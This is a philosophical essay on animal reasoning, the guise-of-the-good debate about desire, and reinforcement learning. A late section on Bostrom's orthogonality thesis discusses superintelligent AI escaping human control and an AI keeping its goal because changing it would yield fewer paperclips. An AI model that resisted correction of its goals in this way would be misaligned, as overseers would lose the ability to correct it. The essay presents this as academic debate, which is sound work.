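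It is less clear how far the constraint should extend. Ana can think that Omar is late and that seven is a prime number, but it would be odd to require her to be able to think that Omar is a prime number. *The generality of particular thought* therefore states the constraint for "some reasonable range" of subjects and properties, and defends only a weak version of it. Philosophers have also used the constraint for different purposes, so *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (Clapp and Duhau 2011) tries to clarify exactly what it states.

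The constraint is about which thoughts someone can have, while inferential promiscuity is about what she can do with them. The philosopher Susan Hurley treats both as marks of full "conceptual abilities", which let a thinker take a piece of information apart, recombine its elements and apply them to quite different subjects.

### Hurley's two conditions

Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, argued that an animal can act for reasons without such abilities. She combined that article with answers to her critics in *Making sense of animals* (2006). Her opponents argue that an agent with a point of view has reasons, and that having reasons requires concepts and inference, so an agent with a point of view needs both. Hurley thinks this argument uses "having reasons" in two senses. In a thin sense, an agent has a reason when something makes an act appropriate from her own perspective.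 In a richer sense, she must also be able to reason from it in general terms. Hurley thinks philosophers confuse the two senses because they start from reasons for belief, where inference matters most, and then treat reasons for action as a variant of these.

She proposes two conditions for a reason to be the agent's own. One, which she calls holism, is that the agent can separate ends from means and recombine them. The same end can lead to different acts when the agent perceives different means to it, and the same act can serve different ends.

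Experiments on rats illustrate what this rules out. Rats that have learned to approach a place where food normally arrives keep approaching even when experimenters make approaching prevent the food from arriving. But rats that have learned to press a lever for food press less when pressing stops producing it. Celia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson concluded that pressing the lever can be an intentional action, while approaching the food is not. Hurley adds that flexibility can be partial, since rats adjust their approach faster than their pressing when the food loses its appeal.

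The other condition is that the agent can make mistakes. There must be a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another. A thermostat meets a simple version of the first condition, because it heats or cools depending on the room's temperature. But if it keeps the room at 15 degrees, nothing in the thermostat makes this a failed attempt at 20 degrees rather than a successful attempt at 15.

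Hurley thinks an animal can meet this condition through a combination of inner complexity and history. It may predict the results of its movements, simulate alternatives, and trade one goal off against another. Evolution has also given its capacities functions, so what it does can differ from what it is supposed to do. She is "inclined to say yes" when she asks whether this is enough, but admits she has no knockdown argument.

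A capacity's function can differ from the animal's goal. A taste for sweetness presumably evolved because it led animals to energy, but a rat that presses a lever for saccharin, which contains none, has made no mistake about how to get something sweet. Hurley would do better to rely on her remark that an agent can try, err and try again, rather than on functions. If a rat keeps changing its methods until it gets something sweet, that is evidence that it wanted something sweet all along.

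She also argues that having concepts would not solve the problem. Suppose a person infers that if Ann outranks Beth and Beth outranks Cath, then Ann outranks Cath, but fails to make the parallel inference about the heights of three trees. He may have misapplied a general rule, or correctly followed a peculiar rule that covers only social rank. This kind of puzzle, which Saul Kripke made famous, arises for people with full command of language, so it is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that mistakes are easy to explain in people but impossible to explain in animals.

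### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley's main claim is that an animal can meet both conditions in one kind of situation and nowhere else. She calls such situations "islands of practical rationality". A monkey might see that A dominates B and B dominates C, conclude that A dominates C, and use that conclusion in pursuing various goals, but the same monkey might be unable to work out which of three trees has the most fruit. Its species could have evolved the first ability without the second if inferences about rank were more valuable to its ancestors.

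Hurley needs such a barrier only to be possible, and the evidence that one exists is mixed. *Processing of ordinality and transitivity by chimps Pan troglodytes* (Boysen et al., 1993) describes an earlier study by Gillan in which three chimpanzees chose between boxes from an ordered series. One chose the correct box consistently, one was inconsistent, and the third succeeded on a second test. So some chimpanzees can make transitive inferences outside social life. Hurley's point is that primates need intensive training to do this in a laboratory but make inferences about rank from a young age in the wild.

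### Choosing less to get more

Her best-known example comes from the psychologist Sarah Boysen's work with a chimpanzee called Sheba. *Responses to quantity* (Boysen and Berntson 1995) reports an experiment in which one chimpanzee chose between two dishes of candy, each holding one to six pieces, while another watched. The watcher got the chosen dish, and the selector got the other. If the dishes held one piece and four, the selector had to choose the dish with one to get four.

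Neither chimpanzee could do this consistently, and both favoured the larger amount. The experimenters then replaced the candy with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. She immediately began choosing the smaller numeral and so got the larger reward. When the experimenters brought back the candy, she again chose the larger amount.

Generosity to the other animal does not explain the result. In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996) tested five chimpanzees trained in counting and removed whatever the animal chose. Hurley notes that no partner was watching this time. All five did badly with candy and improved as soon as they saw numerals instead.

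Hurley suggests that the numerals gave Sheba a reason to choose the smaller amount that she did not have when she was looking at candy. On this reading, her reason was tied to one context, and she couldn't use it in another.

Boysen and Berntson explain the same result by interference. The sight of a large pile of candy triggers a response that the animal can't suppress, and a numeral doesn't. Vlamings et al. (2006), in *How the great apes*, likewise treat the task as a way to study inhibition, and list versions of it with macaques, tamarins, squirrel monkeys, lemurs and orangutans. If this is right, Sheba may have understood the rule throughout, like a dieter who knows that he should leave the cake and eats it anyway. She would have had the same reason with candy as with numerals, but been able to act on it only with numerals.

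The two explanations predict different results when the choice is between a numeral and a dish of real candy. If the pull of food is the only source of difficulty, this choice should be especially hard, because only one side has food. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, found that chimpanzees did about as well overall on these mixed pairs as on pairs of numerals. Of the five animals, three succeeded and two were at chance, one because it kept choosing candy and the other because it kept choosing numerals. Hurley thinks the overall result favours her explanation. She adds that replacing the candy with rocks did not significantly help, although rocks are not tempting.

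This evidence does not settle the matter. The experimenters thought that having to read a numeral put the animals in a more numerical frame of mind, which weakened the pull of the candy. That explanation combines the two interpretations. When Boysen, Berntson and Mukobi (2001) varied the size of the pieces, five experienced chimpanzees still generally chose the greater mass of candy, and gave more weight to the size of the pieces than to their number. This looks like a response to how much food is in view. Hurley also reports that later work with mixed pairs gave different results from those of 1999. She says her argument does not depend on how the experiments turn out, because they show what evidence of a context-bound reason would look like. This leaves such reasons possible, but does not show whether Sheba had one.

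A related study is harder to explain by temptation, because no food tempted the chimpanzees to choose the wrong answer. David Premack had to train chimpanzees for a long time before they could match pairs by their relation, choosing BB rather than EF when shown AA. Boysen's group tried this task with chimpanzees that had already learned to use tokens for "same" and "different". These chimpanzees did well at once, without training on the task, so it seems that learning the symbols had given them a new ability.

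### Competing for food and sharing it

Chimpanzees may also reason about what others know in only some social situations. In one test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two boxes while a helper watches. The helper leaves, and the experimenter swaps the boxes in full view of the chimpanzee. When the helper returns, she points to the wrong box because she doesn't know about the swap. Children over five choose the other box, while chimpanzees and children under four generally follow the helper's advice.

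In a second test, a low-ranking chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. The low-ranking animal always sees where the food is, and can see whether its rival was watching when the food was hidden or moved. It goes for the food more often if the rival wasn't watching. Chimpanzees may be able to take account of what others have seen when they compete for food, which comes naturally to them, but not when they have to cooperate. Hurley calls this explanation speculative. The animals may only have learned that it is pointless to try for food if a dominant animal's face was present when it was hidden.

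People can be similarly uneven. In Peter Wason's card task, people see four cards, showing D, F, 3 and 7, and have to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. But 90 to 95% choose only the D, or the D and the 3. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that breaking it is cheating.

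A very strict version of the demanding view would therefore count against people too. Hurley replies that we have general abilities that we don't always use, and that our use of language is evidence of them. This seems right, since someone who fails the card task can usually follow an explanation of the answer. Hurley's reply also makes the demanding view easier to defend, by treating it as a claim about what a believer could do.

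### Is folk psychology the right map?

Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that there is a great deal between a rational thinker and a bundle of habits. But he doubts that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, is the right way to describe what lies between them. If its main purposes are to help people make sense of each other, act together and assign moral and legal responsibility, those purposes don't arise with animals. And if it is a poor guide to the mechanisms of the human mind, we should not expect it to describe those of other minds well.

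Godfrey-Smith (2003), in *Folk Psychology Under Stress*, makes the more basic point that Hurley works within a refined version of folk psychology, and that philosophers have not settled how far its categories are meant to describe the mind's causal organization. Until they do, it is hard to know what we are claiming when we say a chimpanzee has a reason.

Hurley answers that many people have probably worked more closely with animals than with people from distant cultures, so interpreting animals may well have had practical uses. She adds that interpretation doesn't need a practical use, since we try to understand historical and fictional people whom we will never meet. As for mechanisms, she thinks interpretation and brain science describe different levels and need not match. She would see no threat to rationality even if the brain turned out to be a "bowl of spaghetti" in which no part corresponds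 to a belief.

This deals with the practical half of Sterelny's objection better than with the half about mechanisms. Hurley accepts that an agent's reason must cause her action in the right way, so she can't ignore causes entirely. She could say that a whole pattern of activity in the spaghetti causes the action. But we would still want to know what distinguishes a chimpanzee that acts for a reason from one that has learned many separate responses, and that depends partly on what is going on inside it. Hurley dismisses the worry that a giant look-up table could produce the same behaviour, partly because no animal works like that. This is a reasonable reply about animals, but it doesn't help with anything that might work that way.

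### What the demanding view still explains

The argument from the rat and the poison shows only that a state with one possible effect should not be called a belief, which is a weaker conclusion than the demanding view. Wright's objection would not apply to a monkey that used its knowledge of rank to choose allies, avoid fights and steal food, even if it could never apply the same reasoning to fruit. The monkey needs several uses for its information, but the argument does not show that it needs every possible use.

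Human beliefs also fall short of the full standard. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but behave as if they thought otherwise. He calls these "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what we say and the states behind what we do both meet such standards imperfectly.

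Still, Stich's contrast explains why we don't think a speaker believes the stored rules of her grammar, and why knowing what people believe is so useful. Once we know that Ana believes there is a postbox outside the bakery, we can predict what she will do if she wants to post a letter, meet a friend or answer a stranger's question. A state that guides only one kind of activity helps us predict only that activity.

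We also have to be careful not to explain too much by positing islands. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby objects to theories that similarly divide a person's beliefs into separate compartments, arguing that these compartments, as philosophers usually invoke them, don't correspond to anything psychological. Likewise, if the only evidence that Sheba has a numeral island is that she succeeds with numerals and fails with candy, positing the island only redescribes her results.

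Versatility also helps to settle what a belief is about. Suppose Hurley is right about Sheba. If Sheba believes that choosing the smaller amount will get her the larger one, it is puzzling that she doesn't act on this belief with candy in front of her. If her belief is only about numerals, she has no belief about the candy and has made no mistake with it. The fewer situations in which she can use what she knows, the less there is to settle which of these beliefs she has.

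## Whether a desire can be for anything

We can understand why Wright's man might want to use the poisonous food, even if he wants to murder his family with it. Suppose instead that he wants the food to be exactly two metres from a window. He doesn't expect anything to come of this, and he doesn't find it pretty or amusing. He could move the food there competently, using true beliefs about where the window is. But philosophers disagree about whether he could really want it there.

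On one view, which we can call open content, an agent can desire any state of affairs it can represent. On the rival view, an evaluative restriction, a desire must present its object as good in some way. An agent who saw nothing good in the poison being two metres from the window could not, then, want it to be there, even if he put it there.

### Wanting as a disposition to act

Defenders of the open view usually trace it to Hume. He thought that we use reason to learn what is true and what leads to what, but not to choose our ends. A desire can rest on a mistake, as when someone longs for a fruit he wrongly believes is delicious, but then his belief is at fault. A man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched need not have made any such mistake.

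Hume's claim is about which desires reason can criticize. Many later philosophers also define a desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring about its object. This definition doesn't mention goodness, so on this view an agent can desire anything it can have beliefs about how to bring about. Lauria and Deonna report that most philosophers since Hume have assumed some view of this kind, but that few have defended it in detail.

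The view that a desire is a disposition to act explains why desires lead to action, and it applies easily to animals and infants. It also counts the yen to drink paint in Davidson's example as an ordinary desire.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe suggested testing the open view by telling someone that you want a saucer of mud and, when he asks what for, that you don't want it for anything, you just want it. As Yao (2019) explains in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, Anscombe expects him to look for something you might find desirable about having the mud, perhaps as a rustic centrepiece for the dining table. If he finds nothing, he will stop taking you seriously. Anscombe similarly says that if a man hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he has no particular reason, we know what his words mean but don't understand him.

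Anscombe called an answer that removes this puzzlement a "desirability characterization". Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, gives the example of a farmer on his way to market. He is going because he wants to buy a Jersey cow, and he wants the cow because a farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to then ask what he wants with something he could do with.

In *On Desiring the Desirable*, Bond (1981) reads Anscombe as saying that a person can be wrong about whether the thing he wants has some good feature, but the feature itself must really be a form of good. Someone who drinks a useless tonic for his health is wrong about the tonic but right that health is good, so we understand him. We would not understand him if he drank it because its name began with T.

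This view is often called "the guise of the good", because it holds that we want things only if they seem good to us. It is too strong if it requires people to be able to *say* what is good about what they want. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, imagines an outsider who joins in the life of a foreign community until he feels moved to take part in one of its rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead. He sees the ritual as somehow desirable but can't yet explain why. Platts thinks that many of us are in this position with our own desires. For example, a lonely husband who kisses a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep might struggle to say what good it does.

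Gosling raises his own difficulty with the example of a man on holiday who wanders round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. The man is plainly reasoning about means, but he is surprised if we ask him what the good of breakfast is. He may agree that it is enjoyable and keeps him going through the morning, but he wanted it because he always has breakfast, not because he had either of those benefits in mind.

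Anscombe could reply that this is a poor example of practical reasoning, and Gosling finds that reply fairly plausible. She also allowed that people sometimes do things just because they feel like it. According to Gosling, she tied "good" only to wanting something for a reason. The restriction is therefore narrower than it first appears, but it still doesn't explain the man with the green books, because he too says he has no particular reason.

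### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn gives a clearer case in *Putting Rationality in its Place*. A man is in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, silence doesn't bother him, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on.

On the dispositional view, the man wants radios to be on. He also seems to meet Davidson's conditions, since he has a pro attitude towards turning on radios, believes that pressing a certain button will turn one on, and presses it because of this attitude and belief. But Quinn thought that the man's state gave him no reason at all to press the button. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, agrees that something is missing. Acting on such an urge feels mechanical and alien to the person, who can't find even an apparent reason for what he is doing.

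Defenders of the open view have tried to explain what is odd about such people without mentioning goodness. James Lenman suggests that the desire for a saucer of mud is odd only because its content is unclear. We don't know whether the speaker wants to own the mud, eat it or look at it, and once he tells us, we know what he wants. But this can't explain what is odd about the radio man, because we know exactly what would satisfy him.

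Another suggestion is that his urge is unconnected with the rest of his mind. So we might add that he approves of the urge and wants it to guide his actions. Yao replies that a man who identified with an urge to drink paint would be more baffling than one who merely had it, and the same seems true of radios. Learning how the urge arose doesn't help either. In Thomas Nagel's example, a thirsty man tries to put a coin into a pencil sharpener. If we learn that someone conditioned him to do this, we can explain his behaviour, but he may look even more like a mechanism.

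But a more resourceful radio man would have more than an urge. Suppose he sees a silent radio on a high shelf and goes to fetch a ladder. On the way he remembers he has a train to catch and decides to come back that evening. We can understand why he went for the ladder. He wanted the radio on and believed the ladder would let him reach it. His state combines with his beliefs and competes with his other aims, as desires do.

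So he has a motivating reason to fetch the ladder, though nobody, including him, can say why he wants the radio on. If Quinn's man only ever reaches for the nearest button, "urge" seems a better word than "desire". Motivating reasons don't have to justify anything, so he can have one even though, as defenders of the evaluative restriction may object, the ladder is no more worth fetching than the radio is worth turning on.

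### Wanting what one thinks is bad

The radio man sees neither good nor bad in what he does, but Michael Stocker pointed to people who seem drawn to things because they are bad. A person in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something because he or someone else values it. Stocker therefore called the guise of the good "clearly and simply false".

Its defenders answer that even this person sees some good in what he is doing, such as exercising his own power. That is probably true of some destructive people. But if we insist that it is true of all of them, whatever they tell us, no example could count against the view.

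Hawkins takes a more difficult case from Gary Watson. A mother exhausted by her baby's crying has a sudden desire to drown the child while bathing it, and the desire horrifies her. If wanting something meant believing it to be good, she would have to believe that drowning her child was good. Saying that she also believes the opposite would turn a moment of temptation into a contradiction. Hawkins allows that some other mother might believe only that the relief would be good, but thinks that describing this mother that way changes what she wants.

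J. David Velleman raised two further problems. One is that many of our desires are quirky, and treating every action as a search for something valuable distorts them. Hawkins illustrates this with Frances, a young badger in a children's book, who eats her lunch so that it "comes out even". If the sandwich takes twelve bites, the pickle and the chocolate bar must take twelve bites too, and the milk twelve sips. Frances likes doing this, but it would be strange to say she believes it is valuable. The other problem is that toddlers want many things before they have any concept of goodness.

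Hawkins's solution is to distinguish seeming good from being believed to be good. The distinction is partly like one in vision, where a stick in water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. Similarly, drowning the baby can seem to the mother like the thing to do, even though she never believes it is good.

This doesn't yet deal with the toddler, because seeing a chocolate bar as a chocolate bar apparently requires the concept of a chocolate bar. So Hawkins turns to José Luis Bermúdez's work on infants. In some experiments, infants showed surprise when one solid object appeared to pass through another. Bermúdez thinks they were sensitive to how objects behave, although they could not yet reason about objects as such. Hawkins proposes that feeling has a similarly simple structure. Before a child knows the word "good", drinking juice already feels to her like a fitting response to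 the juice. Hawkins calls this an "evaluative impression" and holds that desires are such impressions about things we don't yet have or haven't yet done.

Such impressions might also explain how children acquire the concept of good. A parent says "Isn't that juice good?" while the child is enjoying it, and the child connects the word with the feeling. Later the parent says that the broccoli is good. The child feels no pull towards broccoli and has to work out what reason there could be to eat it. But the early impressions never go away, so an adult can still feel drawn to something she firmly believes is bad.

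This is a good answer to Watson and Velleman, though it rests mainly on what desire feels like, and Hawkins accepts that the theory needs much more empirical work. It also concedes a lot. Hawkins doesn't claim that thirst and passing whims involve evaluative impressions. More importantly, her account concerns how the object of a desire appears, and sets no limit on what the object can be. If having a saucer of mud struck someone as a response that simply made sense, he would desire it on her account, even if he could tell us nothing more. Her theory can therefore exclude the radio man, whose urge feels alien to him, without restricting what a desire can be for.

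### Attraction without goodness

Yao thinks that many defenders of the guise of the good face a choice. Some present it as a purely formal claim, on which having any end at all means treating it as good. This protects the claim from Stocker's examples but leaves it unable to explain Anscombe's. If the man who wants mud tells us that he considers having it good in itself, we understand him no better than before. And if he says that he needs the twig of mountain ash to lean against his house, and that twigs leaning against houses are good, we still don't understand what he finds good about them.

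Yao argues that explaining why we are baffled requires limits on content. The person must see something in the object that a human being could plausibly see in it. She connects this with how we treat people. We resent or criticize someone whose cruel desires we understand, but when we can't understand someone's desires at all, we tend to stop criticizing him and instead manage him, study him or keep away.

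But Yao denies that the limits have anything to do with goodness. If someone says she wants a thing "Because it's so shiny!" or "Because it's so huge!", we understand her at once, without supposing that she thinks shininess is good. Yao adds charm as a subtler attraction than these crude ones. People can learn to tell a charming talker from a flatterer, and become more discerning about whom they find charming. This takes intelligence and a trained eye, yet sometimes there is nothing good about the charm they recognize.

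Yao therefore proposes that we can want only what is "naturally attractive" to human beings. She calls things outside this range "adesirable", as opposed to undesirable. Her examples are endlessly counting blades of grass and rubbing one's face along the northeast sides of buildings. She finds a precedent in Aristotle, whose examples of "bestial" desires include plucking out one's hair and eating dirt. He thought such states were less bad than vice but more frightening.

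Someone attracted by charm might always see it as good as well. Yao replies that this claim needs an argument, and that the available ones rely on large theories about human nature. That seems fair, but her own limit is hard to apply because she offers no theory of what is naturally attractive. Eating clay is an established practice in parts of Africa and elsewhere, and some pregnant women crave it. Wanting a saucer of mud may therefore be less puzzling than Anscombe supposed, and Aristotle may not have known people who had such desires. Platts warns that a real effort to understand others can extend the range of desires that make sense to us. If so, our failure to understand a desire is weak evidence that nobody could have it.

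### Two explanations of one gift

Lewis gave a different argument for limits on content, which does not depend on how odd anyone seems. In a 1983 article about the properties that mark real similarities between things, he argued that there is no fact about what anyone believes or wants unless some contents are better candidates than others.

Suppose Grace gives $10 to a charity and will never learn what becomes of the money. The obvious explanation is that she wants to feed a hungry child and believes that her money will do so. A rival explanation is that she wants to make a child ill and believes that her money will do that. Each desire fits its belief, and each pair would lead her to make the gift. The numbers can match exactly:

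| | Ordinary interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the money feeds a child | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that it makes a child ill | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| How much she values feeding a child | +10 | −10 |
| How much she values making a child ill | −10 | +10 |
| Expected value of giving | 9 − 1 = 8 | −1 + 9 = 8 |

If keeping the $10 is worth 2 to her, both interpretations imply that she will give it away.

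More evidence may not help us choose between the interpretations. Suppose Grace reads that the charity's food is contaminated, and stops giving. On the ordinary interpretation, she now thinks there is a 90% chance that her money would make a child ill, so giving has a value of 1 − 9 = −8. The perverse interpreter says that she took the report as a sign that the food is wholesome. On this reading, she is now 90% sure that her money would feed a child, which she would hate, so the value of giving is also −8.

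Grace also feeds hungry children herself and is upset when one of them falls ill, which rules out a simple wish to make children ill. But the perverse interpreter can say that she wants children to be well where she can see them and ill where she can't. Lewis argues more generally that if two possibilities would look the same to Grace and involve the same behaviour, we can exchange their probabilities and values, and the new interpretation will fit what she does equally well. A realist can't settle the matter just by looking inside her head, because Lewis already takes into account what her inner states cause and what causes them.

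Lewis's solution is part of the principle of charity. An interpreter should presume that people's beliefs and desires have "eligible" contents, which don't depend on arbitrary divisions. For example, we should interpret someone as wanting a long life, not as wanting a long life unless she was born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thinks this presumption is part of what makes a state a desire for one thing and not another, rather than a discovery about human psychology. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* notes that his theory of natural properties was a late addition to his philosophy, and disputes the orthodox interpretation of how he used it.

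Evidence can overturn the presumption. Lewis considers "quaddition", Saul Kripke's invented operation that matches addition for small numbers but always gives 5 once the numbers are large enough. Someone doing sums normally intends to add. But she could decide to start quadding to tease philosophers, and if she told herself so in those words, that would be evidence that she intended to quadd.

Lewis's argument therefore supports Anscombe less than one might expect. It justifies attributing ordinary desires when we have no evidence of stranger ones, but it does not make any desire impossible. A saucer of mud is also not a gerrymandered object. We may hesitate to say that a man wants one because little in most people's lives would lead them to want mud, but we would drop that presumption if he kept asking for it and was pleased when he got it.

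### Intelligence and final goals

The same dispute bears on what a machine could want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He says we can easily imagine an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

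Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, which helps with counting sand just as it helps with curing diseases. He grants that a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we chose.

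Hume's view would support the thesis. If beliefs can't move an agent without a desire, then a machine could learn everything there is to know about value and keep counting grains of sand. But Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a belief or a desire.

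Bostrom also sets aside Derek Parfit's argument that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Bostrom replies that this man could still be excellent at planning, and therefore intelligent in the relevant sense. Lewis would presume against attributing such an arbitrary preference to anyone, but we would have good grounds for doing so if a man kept booking his most painful dental treatment for Tuesdays and was sorry each time Tuesday came.

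Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have challenged the use of the orthogonality thesis in arguments that AI threatens human survival. Such arguments typically claim that machines may become far more intelligent than we are and escape our control, and that their goals could be anything. Müller and Cannon argue that these claims rely on different notions of intelligence. The first claim concerns general intelligence, of the kind that people have, and people can think about whether their goals are worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. If they are right, we can't combine the two claims into one argument.

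Bostrom's earlier article suggests a reply. Skill at prediction and planning might be enough to make a system very powerful, even if it weren't fully rational in some richer sense. And a machine able to examine its goals might still keep them. If it cares only about paperclips, it can foresee that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which gives it a reason not to change. Bostrom accepts some exceptions, such as when a machine could win others' trust by adopting a new goal. The reply is reasonable, and it shows that a machine could reflect on its goal without changing it. But it doesn't show that a system could acquire abilities as general as ours while its judgements about what is worthwhile had no effect on what it did.

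Bostrom needs only the claim that a capable system could be organized around almost any end, not the open view of desire. If a desire is a disposition to bring something about, the paperclip machine wants paperclips. If Anscombe is right and the machine sees nothing good in paperclips, it doesn't want them and has no reason to make them, but it will make them anyway. Yao's limit concerns what is attractive to human beings, so we can't infer from it what could move a machine.

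Müller and Cannon's side needs more than the evaluative restriction to rule out a very intelligent paperclip maker. They would have to show that enough intelligence brings some grasp of which ends are worth having, and that this grasp would change what the machine pursued. The guise of the good doesn't establish either claim, because it requires only that agents see some good in what they want, and people have seen good in terrible things. Yao observes that, on Anscombe's account, even the desires of a genocidal Nazi officer are intelligible.

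## Reinforcement learning systems and narrow goals

Bostrom's paperclip maker is imaginary, but engineers already build machines that learn to bring about particular results, often using reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, it learns to choose the actions that lead to the most total reward. Its designers decide what earns reward. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) describes DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do. DQN's reward is the change in the game score.

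A reward measures how well things went, but not what the system should have done instead. It may also arrive long after the action that made it possible. Reinforcement learning systems deal with these problems in two main ways.

### Stored values and models

DQN uses a method called Q-learning. For each state *s* and action *a*, the system keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will follow if it does *a* in *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error, which is

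R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot can either press a button that opens a door to a charger worth 10, or take a small battery worth 3, which ends the attempt. All its estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and it corrects half of each error.

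1. On the first attempt, it presses the button and earns nothing, so its estimate for pressing stays at 0. It then uses the charger, and its estimate for that rises to 5.
2. On the second attempt, the error for pressing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The estimate for the charger rises to 7.5.
3. On the third attempt, the error for pressing is 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 4.5.

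The robot now assigns a higher value to pressing the button than it could ever assign to taking the battery. Pressing has never earned a reward by itself, but it led to the charger, so credit for the charger has passed back to it.

Q-learning is "model-free" because the robot records only how much reward tends to follow its actions, not what they lead to. A "model-based" system records what its actions lead to. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm with one table for the state each action is likely to produce and another for the reward in each state. It chooses an action by working through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adding up the rewards in each, and taking the first step of the sequence with the highest total.

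### Making the outcome worthless

An animal that works for food might also rely on stored values or on a model of what its actions produce. Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues tested this by putting rats off a food they had learned to work for and watching whether the rats kept working.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts the original experiment, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some rats the pellets together with an injection that made them ill, and gave others the pellets and the injection at different times. In the final test the lever delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats that had learned to dislike the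 pellets still pressed less than the others.

Balleine and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which gave a more complicated result. To get a sugar solution, eight thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and another eight had to do the reverse. Half of the sixteen rats had the injection immediately after drinking the sugar, and half had it six hours later, which earlier work had shown was too late to put them off. During training the two injection groups had performed the second action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. The next day, in 30 minutes without any sugar, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times (F(1, 14) = 11.9). But the groups did not differ in how often they performed the first action (F < 1).

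In a follow-up, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water. So an action some way from the reward seems to change only when the animal has learned by experience that the reward is now unpleasant. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

This helps settle whether Butterfill's rat pressed only out of habit. Tasting sugar should not weaken a mere habit before the rat presses again and sees what happens.

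Some rats do fail the test. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats were trained to press different levers in response to different signals. When tested without sucrose pellets, those that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed as much as the others. Balleine, Killcross and Dickinson (2003), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Basolateral Amygdala on Instrumental Conditioning*, found that rats with damage to this brain region could still learn to press levers and pull chains for food but were less sensitive to a loss in the food's value. Learning which actions bring rewards and keeping track of the rewards' value therefore seem to be separable abilities. Someone who watched the rats only during training might not notice the difference.

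### Two programs take the test

Suppose a lever delivers food worth 10 and a chain delivers sugar worth 6. We train a model-free program and a model-based program until their records are accurate. We then give each program some of the food away from the lever, and this time the food is worth 0.

| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs before the change | 10 | 6 | lever |
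| Stored values after the change | 10 | 6 | lever |
| Model after the change | lever → food → 0 | chain → sugar → 6 | chain |

The model-free program has stored the number 10 for the lever, but not where the 10 came from. Learning that food is worthless does not change that number. The program has to press the lever and receive a reward lower than the stored value. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value falls to 9, then 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, so it switches to the chain after five worthless meals. The model-based program switches at once. Shea (2008) describes this kind of immediate sensitivity as the signature of goal-directed decision-making, as opposed to habit.

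The model-based program still has to get the new value into its reward table, and rats seem to have a similar problem. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead, the rats behaved as if they did not know that sugar water is especially satisfying to a thirsty animal, unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. Rats without that experience presumably knew that the lever produced sugar water but had not learned how much it was worth to them in this new state.

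### Is a stored value a desire?

A high stored value moves the program to act, as a desire would. But if someone disconnects the lever while the food is as good as ever, the model-free program presses, gets nothing, and lowers its value for the lever from 10 to 9, exactly as it did when the food became worthless. Because it stores only a single number for the lever, it cannot distinguish a change of belief ("the lever no longer gives me food") from a change of desire ("I no longer want food").

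The model-based program changes a different table in each case. When the lever stops working, it corrects its record of what the lever does and leaves the value of food at 10. If it then learns that a button delivers food, it will press the button. The model-free program would have to learn the value of pressing the button from scratch.

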